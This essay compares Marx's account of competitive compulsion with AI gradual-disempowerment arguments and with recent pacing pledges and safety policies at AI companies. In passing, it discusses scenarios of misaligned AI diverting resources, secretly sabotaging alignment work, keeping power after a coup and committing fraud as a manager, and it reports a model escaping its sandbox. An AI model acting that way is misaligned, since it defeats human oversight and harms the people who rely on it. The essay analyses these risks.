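Davidson also tried to write a convincing story in which everyone loses power. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread over several rival regions, and hundreds more companies adapt AI for particular customers. The AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power over the world. It gives its user a little of what she wants and uses the rest of the resources for its own purposes.

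People might still use such AI because it helps them beat other people. Suppose a cautious owner controls £1 million, all of which serves her wishes. Her rival lets the AI build a business worth £1 billion but benefits from only 1% of it. The rival still has £10 million to use as she likes, ten times as much as the cautious owner, while the other £990 million serves purposes that no human cares about.

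People then adopt beliefs that make this respectable. Some decide that an AI has as much right to pursue its preferences as anyone else, or that AI should inherit the future, a view Davidson calls successionism. Others say they don't care what happens in twenty years. A few people keep asking for truthful AI, but everyone else takes their warnings as personal attacks. Companies then stop selling systems that make them look bad.

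In this story the elite numbers in the hundreds, including senior staff of AI companies, government officials and owners. They don't expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to stop. Some refuse to make deals with people they consider wicked, even when both sides would gain. They also can't verify each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep an agreement. The second country refuses because it fears that the inspecting AI will pass on its secrets. This matches the case in the bargaining example above where cheating could stay hidden for four years.

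The story depends on misaligned AI, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's original claim. He therefore tried a version in which developers can make truthful and obedient AI but customers prefer to be flattered. Companies stop offering the truthful kind and deceive even themselves about it, until nobody who matters is warned. A few dissenters could let their own AI compete as hard as everyone else's and spend the proceeds on what they value, which AI researchers call "strategy stealing". The dissenters would keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be less than 1%, and a majority could outvote them on how to use the rest.

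Davidson found both versions more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought them unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. Beliefs often change radically because older generations die, which he doesn't expect to happen in this future. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems research the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. These systems would improve alignment further if they were good enough to help, but if they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

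The second version also shows that the dispute is partly about labels. If a few cautious billionaires keep 1% of the world's resources and AI uses the rest for things nobody wants, the billionaires are still very powerful by today's standards. Most people would not choose this outcome, which Davidson could call power concentration and Kulveit could call disempowerment.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

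Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* comes closer to the outcome Davidson expects. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect states to neglect people whose work no longer brings in money, and they expect companies to do the same. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. For example, parents may still want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has little reason to fund schools. *The Intelligence Curse* expects automation to start at the bottom of organisations and move up, ending social mobility before automation reaches the executives.

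Drago and Laine make the same comparison with oil states as Kulveit and colleagues, and suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. They would worry if rich countries started to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil.

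Their evidence also shows that rulers with such incomes can behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think a credible threat of revolt leads some autocrats to build welfare states.

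Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to protect people from rulers with AI, because surveillance and cheap drones could defeat a revolt, and a ruler who gives in under pressure can return to repression later. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions built before the money from AI arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it must explain why the means of correction fail. Drago and Laine explain this for autocracies, but their case is weaker for a country where voters can still remove the government.

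This account doesn't require anyone to plan a seizure of power, unlike an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people deliberately use AI systems to take over a state. A general with obedient AI doesn't need officers who might inform on him or refuse to join. Davidson worries more about coups than about the intelligence curse because a coup would leave fewer people in power.

The two routes may also reinforce each other. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that power grabs, growing economic inequality and the loss of reliable public information could combine to take power from the public. For instance, people who have lost their economic leverage are less able to resist a coup. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives more than a 50% chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy, a figure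 based on the author's own judgement. It also presents a simulation in which the time to prevent this runs out around 2027, a result that follows from the model's assumptions. The author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and asks for criticism of those assumptions.

A coup could also end with the conspirators losing control to AI, an outcome Davidson considers unlikely. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that conspirators have to trust AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI is misaligned, they have given it an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

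### A state that takes the owners' property

Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes similar stages without a coup. He imagines AI systems doing all the work, a state that enforces property rights, and between them a thin layer of human owners who do nothing useful. The owners' wealth consists of legal titles, which have value only to the extent that the state is willing to enforce them.

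Then a war threatens the state's existence, and the state needs the owners' planes and factories. The owners object and sue. The state arrests them and takes their property, and nobody defends them, since they have no army and the unemployed majority already dislikes them. The next morning, generals and members of Congress are on the board of a missile company run by an AI, and the AI keeps building missiles.

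One objection is that states that respect property usually do better than states that confiscate it. Borretti replies that this is true because people work less if they expect the state to take what they earn, whereas obedient AI would work as hard as before. The American experience in the Second World War partly supports him. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he defied a government order. But the government returned the business in 1945. It still needed companies and their managers after the war, whereas the state Borretti describes could use obedient AI instead.

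Guive Assadi defends a future in which owners are just as idle but keep their property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes letting AI systems own property too. Humans could then live entirely on income from what they own, even if AI had no use for their labour. AI owners would leave human property alone because taking it might unsettle the capital markets that they rely on too. This gives AI systems a reason not to rob humans, but it answers Borretti only if AI owners are also strong enough to stop a government that is fighting for survival.

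Borretti thinks the officials who take the property will lose power next. They have a fraction of the information their AI systems have, and they have to sleep. If an enemy attacks at night, AI can organise the counter-attack before anyone wakes the president. He argues that states that remove people from such decisions win, and that eventually the remaining leaders choose from options written by AI, which can predict every choice.

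This last stage has a weakness. The owners lose their property because the AI obeys the state completely. If it keeps obeying, the generals can let it run the war and still order it to make peace. They lose control only if it stops obeying or if they stop wanting anything other than what it advises. Borretti doubts that a superhuman AI would be content to serve us forever, so for him the danger is misaligned AI after all. If the AI does stay obedient, his argument gives investors a good reason to fear governments, but the officials remain in charge.

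### How many people, whose wants and what cost

An agreement among the people who hold power is harder to sustain when there are more of them, because any one member can break it. If each member has a 99% chance of keeping it in a given year, independently of the rest, 24 people have a 79% chance of getting through the year without a breach, and 300 people have a 5% chance. Davidson's doubts assume a group of roughly the smaller size, while his best case for the opposite view needs the larger one. Democratic checks and balances increase the number of people who hold power, and coups and confiscations reduce it. The people left in power after a coup might therefore find it easier to stop a race, but nobody else could stop them from doing as they liked.

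Much also depends on whose instructions an AI system follows when a leader disagrees with the institution, and on who can rewrite its rules. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* discussed a company head who wants to use AI to take control of the future. The commenter thought the rest of the company would probably go along with it and doubted that a board would stop him, so the only hard part would be getting the AI to cooperate. He could become a dictator if the AI follows him. If it instead follows written rules that he can't change, he may be closer to Kulveit's king, but those rules would also protect everyone else from him.

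Restraint may be much harder in some decisions than in others. Asking a truthful AI whether a plan will leave its owner powerless takes an afternoon, and a rival gains almost nothing by skipping it. Having people check the AI's work takes much more effort, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that companies may drift into a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity soars while human control disappears. Davidson's leaders can hold back when a month's delay might lose a company a few customers. When the delay might lose their country a war, they may hand over the decision even though they know what they are giving up.

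## How tightly competition binds the heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies often say that competition keeps them from slowing down, so what they say and do is a good test of how far it binds them. In June 2025 Elon Musk told start-up founders that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would arrive with or without him, and that he could then be either a spectator or a participant. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

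On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it within nine hours. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take regardless of what others did was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He wrote that limits on speed would need agreement between companies, and eventually between governments, and that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

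Promises like these are weak evidence of compulsion, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires no action until everyone else slows down. Musk also differs from Marx's mill owner, who must buy the new machine or lose his living. Musk was already the richest person in the world and could have stayed a spectator in great comfort, though he stood to lose influence over a technology he thought dangerous. Amodei likewise argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments will. That may be a good reason to build it, but it is a judgement about what would happen otherwise, and people can act on such a judgement without being forced to.

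### An agreement that might be illegal

The Staffordshire pottery owners thought an agreement among themselves would not hold. An agreement among AI companies might also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and a joint decision to improve products more slowly could count as such a conspiracy. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety.

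Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

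Some of the pressure to compete therefore comes from a statute, which Congress could amend. But the companies began talking without an exemption, so the law had made cooperation risky but not impossible. The companies also have a commercial reason to want the exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the government's suspicion that they wanted protection from competitors. Berkowitz quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who similarly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had been seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies the rules are supposed to restrain.

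### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some companies had already made their safety policies depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it requires before releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

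The clause has a sensible defence. If a rival has released a model that helps anyone write malicious software, people can use that model when OpenAI refuses to help them, so the refusals prevent few attacks while inconveniencing honest customers. This defence would apply equally to a charity, because it does not depend on OpenAI being in financial trouble.

When several companies follow the same rule, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them, much as the cheapest producer does in Marx's example. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and three companies at 8 are each willing to drop to one point above the least careful competitor. If a fourth company releases a dangerous model at 3, the other three can all drop to 4, and each can truthfully say that it is still stricter than the fourth. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk would prevent this if the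 company judged the risk accurately, but weaker safeguards would save it money, which gives it a reason to underestimate the risk.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar rules before OpenAI. In a note in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A year later Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing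 ahead".

These policies are better evidence than speeches, because a company that departs from its policy has to explain why. They show that managers expect rivals' conduct to affect their own. But these managers decided in advance how far they would be willing to lower their standards to match a competitor, whereas Marx's struggling mill owner discovers the going price when he tries to sell his cloth. The word "may" in OpenAI's clause also allows the company to keep its standards unchanged.

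### Companies that held back alone

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's test scores. If competition left a firm no freedom, it could not give anything up unless its rivals did the same, so the decision suggests that Moonshot had some. But it may have lost Moonshot very little business, because few customers buy a general-purpose model to break into computers. The decision is still evidence against the assumption, common among American opponents of a slowdown, that Chinese developers have no scruples about safety.

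Anthropic also restricts access to some of its strongest models. In November 2026 it offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity, but it sold Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic could still sell to most of its customers, so the restriction did not require it to sacrifice much.

Governments imposed other restrictions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These cases show that a leading developer can keep its best product off the market for some weeks and survive, but they are not evidence of what the companies would have done voluntarily.

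Pausing the training of new models hurts a company more, because it delays everything the company will sell later. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment used to test it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety. Those resources were also under other pressure, since in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

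Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and align it more closely with Anthropic's intentions. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei also promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any new model that "advances the frontier" to help build more capable ones.

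Amodei called a six-week pause very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that it would set Anthropic back by more than six weeks, because the company was also moving many researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

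The delay looks small, though, compared with Anthropic's own recent speed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year with a six-week halt to all work would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. We can infer little from this about Anthropic's position against OpenAI or Google, which may have sped up as well.

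Investors did not obviously punish the company either. Anthropic completed the largest stock market flotation on record on 19 November, two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and one good day doesn't show that investors would accept a year's delay. Customers may be less patient. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that the companies' September pledges unsettled some start-ups that build products on their models.

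The evidence fits the view that competition lets a company hold back, but only to a limited extent. For a company near the front, the limit seems to be at least a few weeks, and nobody has tested it much further.

### A founder whom shareholders cannot remove

Some leaders also have little to fear from their investors. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares, but his shares carry extra votes, which give him a majority of the vote. In September 2025 he said that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that being too slow was the greater risk. When Meta raised its spending forecasts the following month, its shares fell by about 11% in a day. Outside shareholders appear to have wanted him to spend less on the race, but his voting majority let him ignore them.

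Zuckerberg resembles Henry Ford, who used his majority to reinvest when his co-owners wanted dividends. Such cases make it harder to argue that investors force reluctant founders to expand. Competition can still threaten a founder with a secure majority, because he can lose his customers, and Zuckerberg may have feared that a rival's AI would do to Meta what smartphones did to older phone makers. But he had enormous profits from advertising, so building AI slowly would have threatened Meta's importance long before its survival.

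### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure was meant to resist commercial pressure. A nonprofit board controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products. Investors had no seats on the board, and its legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors used their clear legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

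Altman returned five days later with a new board, which no longer included three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at around $86 billion.

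The board failed the test of effective control because it could decide who was chief executive but could not enforce the decision. The directors could still have refused to back down and let the staff leave. Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The board therefore had the power to destroy OpenAI but not to direct it, and most of the directors did not want to destroy it.

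The people who defeated the board were Altman, his employees, Microsoft's executives and other investors. No AI system took part in the decision. The market mattered because it gave the staff other jobs to take and a lot of money to lose, but 700 people still had to sign a letter. The episode is good evidence that money and scarce skills can overwhelm a formal right to decide, but it does little to show that humans are losing control to AI. If anything, the employees won because OpenAI could not do without them, and a board with AI systems that could do the employees' work might have been able to ignore the letter.

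Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is not clear evidence about pressure to race. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the speed of development. Many people had assumed that the directors wanted to slow him down.

Altman defeated his own board in five days, so he hardly seems a helpless servant of the company. But his power depended on how he wanted to use it. The staff and investors who rescued him expected OpenAI to keep growing, and they might not have rescued a chief executive dismissed for trying to shut down its most profitable product. Altman probably had great power to lead OpenAI in the direction its backers favoured and much less to reverse its course. This is close to Isaak Rubin's reading of Marx, in which the pressure comes from the position and the person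 holding it can resist only up to a point.

### Whether compulsion excuses

If competition limits what these leaders can do, it may also limit how far we can blame them. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx declined to hold individual capitalists responsible, and a chief executive could use this as a defence. The executive could argue that people deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have avoided, and that if one company stopped, its rivals would build the same systems a few months later, perhaps less carefully. Stopping would then ruin the company without making anyone safer, so nobody could reasonably demand it.

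The defence depends on what "reasonably" means. Under English criminal law, duress is an excuse when somebody threatens the defendant with death or serious injury, but not when the threat is only to his money. An executive who resigns from an AI company gives up a lot of income but remains rich. He could reply that a less scrupulous person would take over, which is often true of mill owners too. That may show that resigning would do no good, but it doesn't show that he had no choice. Anyone who does harm that somebody else would otherwise have done could make the same reply.

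Companies also help decide the rules they compete under, although the defence treats competition as something outside their control. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect businesses to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people with AI. A company that campaigns against a common rule, then says it can't act alone without one, has helped create the situation it uses as an excuse.

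The AI industry was divided over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Musk supported the bill. The governor vetoed it that September.

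A company may oppose a bill because it is badly written, so a fairer test is whether the company then worked for a better one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a leading donor in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed strict state AI laws and favoured lighter national ones. In November 2026 he and Altman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and he now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this but thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. On this evidence, Amodei can say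 with more justification than Brockman that he cannot slow down much alone.

The argument that competition also compels this lobbying is unconvincing for most industry-wide rules. A rule that costs every competitor the same amount gives none of them an advantage, so fear of rivals is no reason to oppose it. A company does have that reason if the rule would bind it but not its foreign competitors, or would burden it more than the others. Otherwise, it is probably defending the whole industry's profits against the public, and it can't blame its competitors for that.

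In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the American philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a way to think about people who contribute to harm under pressure. She imagined Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. The landlord, the letting agents and the employers in the suburbs may all have treated her decently and obeyed the law. Her trouble comes mostly from many people pursuing ordinary goals under accepted rules. Young called this structural injustice, and concluded that everyone who takes part in it shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy.

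Young had also written about clothing factories whose managers said they would go out of business if they alone improved conditions. She did not excuse managers who abused their workers, but she thought there was some truth in what they said about the industry, and that blaming only them left its structure in place. She thought how much each person should do depends on how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it, how much they stand to gain from changing it and how easily they can act with others. By those standards, the heads of AI companies have more responsibility than almost anyone. They can easily contact one another and reach senators, and some of them are billionaires because of the race they want to slow.

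In the preface to *Capital*, Marx thought an individual owner could not be held to account for the system, but he still expected owners as a class to be able to change its laws. He told the ruling classes that their own interests required them to clear away every obstacle to the working class's development that laws could remove.

Young wanted this responsibility to be forward-looking, because people who expect blame tend to defend themselves instead of helping. Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that this lets people off too easily. She argued that we can eventually blame someone who has a duty to help change a process and does nothing for years. An executive who could not safely stop in 2024 may have had a good excuse for not stopping, but he needs a different one if he spent the next two years paying to defeat the laws that would have let him stop safely.

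## Where Marx's account and the AI account differ

Marx and Kulveit et al. both start from the complaint that anyone who holds back will lose out to someone who doesn't. They differ over what people lose as a result and whether an economy can grow without human workers.

| | Marx's capitalist | Owner or official in the AI account |
|---|---|---|
| What does the compelling | Rival firms with lower costs | Rival firms and states that rely on AI |
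| How it works on the person | He makes growth his own aim or loses the business | She hands over decisions or loses her place to someone who will |
| What the person keeps | Command over workers and a large income | A title, and perhaps a good income |
| Whether someone can replace the person | Yes, another capitalist | Yes, a more willing person and later an AI system |
| What could end it | Workers taking over the means of production | Shared limits on AI, while people still have the leverage to impose them |

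Marx's account ends more hopefully than the AI account. Marx thought capitalism was training and assembling the people who would end it. Kulveit and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

### Selection among competitors

Both accounts rest on selection, so neither requires a conspiracy or bad intentions. In a hypothetical industry of a hundred cotton mills, ten owners reinvest nearly all their profit and ninety prefer to spend theirs. If one in ten of the spenders goes bankrupt each year and a reinvesting owner buys the mill, only about eleven spenders are left after twenty years, even though no owner has changed his mind. A similar process could leave companies and ministries in the hands of people who are happy to let AI decide. On both accounts, putting better-intentioned people in charge is therefore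 unlikely to solve the problem.

But selection depends on competitors failing, and if only one spender in a hundred went bankrupt each year, about 74 of the ninety would remain after twenty years. Small cotton mills failed often, but large AI companies and states seldom do, so selection among them is slow. Much of the pressure on their leaders comes from their expectations of what rivals will do, which they can sometimes change by talking to each other.

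There may be villains even when an explanation doesn't need them. For example, the mill owners who started their machines fifteen minutes early knew they were cheating their workers.

The two accounts differ most on whether competition can remove people from control. In 1860 every mill needed a person to run it, so competition could replace one owner with another but not do away with owners. If AI can run a mill, competition may favour mills in which no person decides anything.

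### Command over workers

Marx's capitalist can no longer choose his goals, since he has to make his money grow, but he keeps command over other people. In an 1864 manuscript included in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx says that the worker comes under the capitalist's "command, the direction, and the overall supervision". The capitalist stretches the working day as far as he can and makes sure that nobody wastes time. Marx adds that an employer becomes a capitalist in the full sense only when he has enough workers to give up manual work and spend all his working time directing them. By the figures in chapter 12 of *Capital*, where each worker earns five shillings a day and produces a surplus of one, it takes five workers to support one employer at a worker's standard of living, and more if he wants to expand.

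*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a greater loss than Marx did, because owners eventually lose their command over others' work. Marx's capitalist must pursue profit, but he still decides who works for him and on what terms, and he is well paid, so he has good reason to defend the arrangement. An owner who notices the loss of command while she can still act on it has much less reason to defend the arrangement.

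An owner who automates may not notice that she is losing control, because for a while automation would give her more command than any mill owner had. The Staffordshire pottery owners could not get their potters to work steadily on Mondays, whereas AI can work every day. Her instructions would also pass through obedient software instead of foremen with their own opinions, so the results would be closer to what she asked for. Marx's capitalist loses the choice of ends as soon as he has competitors, but the owner who automates loses command only if the software also stops doing what she wants.

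### Consciousness and a will

Marx thought capital needed a person to act for it, because money can't decide to buy cotton and a spinning machine can't sign a contract. In the 1864 manuscript he says the things that employ the worker have a consciousness and will of their own only "in the shape of the capitalist". Although the capitalist acts under compulsion, capital can't do without him, so he can charge for his role.

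AI might do this part of the job too. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) notes that Marx expected automation to abolish wage labour eventually but did not foresee non-human agents controlling capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a book review on the website Non.copyriot, suggests that high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells shares in fractions of a second, could already personify capital much as an institution does.

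Whether such software is conscious matters less than Marx's phrase suggests. The capitalist's job is to compare returns and keep moving money to where it will grow, without getting bored or sentimental. A trading program can do that without any inner life. It would even fit Marx's definition of the capitalist better than any human, since human owners also have family obligations and personal tastes.

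The software still lacks legal standing. A trading program acts for a bank, and the bank answers to shareholders. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Rules like this keep a person in the capitalist's role, but they don't guarantee that the person does anything in it. Marx had seen capitalists who did nothing in that role long before computers.

### Companies run by hired managers

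In 1839 the English socialist John Francis Bray wrote that if every capitalist in the United Kingdom vanished, no wealth would vanish with them. He argued that production needs capital but not capitalists. Marx copied the passage into his 1864 manuscript. Marx thought it a fair reply to economists who defined capital as tools and materials, since that definition gives no reason why anyone should own them and live off the proceeds.

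Joint-stock companies, which raise money by selling shares, partly proved Bray right. In chapter 27 of *Capital Vol. III*, Marx says they turn the capitalist who runs a business into "a mere manager, administrator of other people's capital", and the owner into "a mere money-capitalist", who collects dividends much as a lender collects interest. Marx thought the manager's salary was, or should be, the wage of a skilled worker. He called the arrangement "private production without the control of private property".

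Engels added an example from the chemical industry. The United Alkali Trust had combined more than thirty British plants into one firm, and their former owners received shares worth about £5 million in total. The same people went on running the technical side of each plant, but a central management took over the business decisions. The former owners kept their wealth as minority shareholders but lost control of their factories. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that other people gained the control that these owners gave up.

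If a manager is a skilled worker, then a company that replaces its chief executive with AI has automated one more job, and its capitalists, the shareholders, still own it. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about executives therefore extends Marx's prediction about spinners. The shareholders' position may not change much, because they already relied on somebody who knew more about the business than they did.

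Owners' reliance on managers was often expensive. Marx complained of company promoters, speculators and directors in name only, and he thought people who managed other people's money took risks that an owner would have "anxiously" weighed. Engels pointed to the Panama Canal company, in which French savers had sunk about one and a half billion francs. Shareholders can protect themselves from a bad manager by dismissing him, suing him or selling their shares. They could do the same with a bad AI manager, but only if they could recognise one, and an AI system might devise a fraud much harder to untangle than those that took human accountants years.

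Marx wrongly expected joint-stock companies to be a transitional stage towards ownership by the "associated producers", meaning everyone who works in a business, from the manager to the day labourer. Engels thought that United Alkali had prepared the chemical industry for takeover by the nation, but in 1926 the company became part of Imperial Chemical Industries, a bigger joint-stock company. Full automation would make the transition Marx expected impossible, because a factory with no employees has no associated producers to take ownership of it.

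### A capitalism that no longer needs people

*Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) takes the idea of capital without people further than Marx did. It begins with a line Marx wrote in 1844, that in the end "an inhuman power rules over everything". Marx was writing about workers who control neither what they make nor how they make it, though he added in brackets that this applied to the capitalist too. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that AI completes the process, and they call it the power of autonomous capital.

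Their argument starts from fairly ordinary technology. They expect AI to become infrastructure, as railways and electricity did, so that every business has to rent it from a few very large companies. Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) quotes their view that the aim is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". In a 2019 interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford warned that AI may free capital from humans, rather than free humans from capital as some people hope. He also doubted that a basic income would be the remedy, since recipients would still have to buy everything they needed from companies they had no power over.

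The more speculative part of the book concerns AGI. Marx counted machines as constant capital, which passes its own cost on to the product and adds nothing more. He put animals in the same category because he thought only humans could plan, imagine and learn to do almost anything. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reply that animals are cleverer than Marx believed and that machines are catching up. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played moves that people would have called creative if a human had made them. A machine that could take on any task would no longer differ from a worker in the way Marx thought it did.

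Besides being able to work, a worker in Marx's sense is free to sell his labour and has to sell it, because he owns nothing else to live on. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* explains how AGI might meet both of these further conditions. It would need the legal standing to make contracts, and it would have to work to pay for its own electricity and computing power. Companies could then hire AI workers, pay them less than their work brought in and keep the difference. Capitalism would continue with a new working class, and humanity would become "outdated hardware", a phrase Khreiche quotes from *Inhuman Power*.

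The AI account has trouble explaining why anyone would free AI systems from their owners. A company that owns an AI system already gets everything it produces for the cost of electricity. If the company gave the system a contract and a bank account, it would pay at least as much and might have to negotiate. Lawmakers might grant AI systems property for other reasons, as Guive Assadi proposes, but competition gives firms no motive to ask for it.

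### Whether profit needs human workers

Most Marxists would say that machines could not produce a profit without workers. In the 1864 manuscript, Marx argues that spindles and cotton are capital only where their owner can hire people to work with them, just as a chair with a velvet cover is a throne only in some situations. Among legally free people, he says, there is no surplus value without wages, "hence no capital and no capitalist". Kulveit and colleagues assume the opposite. They imagine American workers' share of national income, which has been about 60% for over a century, falling towards zero while the economy booms.

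Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* applies Marx's rule to robots that do all necessary work and build their own replacements, and concludes that a world they ran would not be capitalist. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, finds two separate processes in Marx: a recurring struggle over wages and profits, and a one-way replacement of people by machines. Only the second process could end in a non-capitalist world run by robots.

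Marxists disagree about why machines create no value, and the answer affects what AI could change. One view credits humans with special creative powers, in which case a sufficiently creative machine would create value too. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects this reading and points out that Marx mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power". If value comes instead from a relation between people who buy and sell labour, making a machine more intelligent will not make it a worker, though changing the law might.

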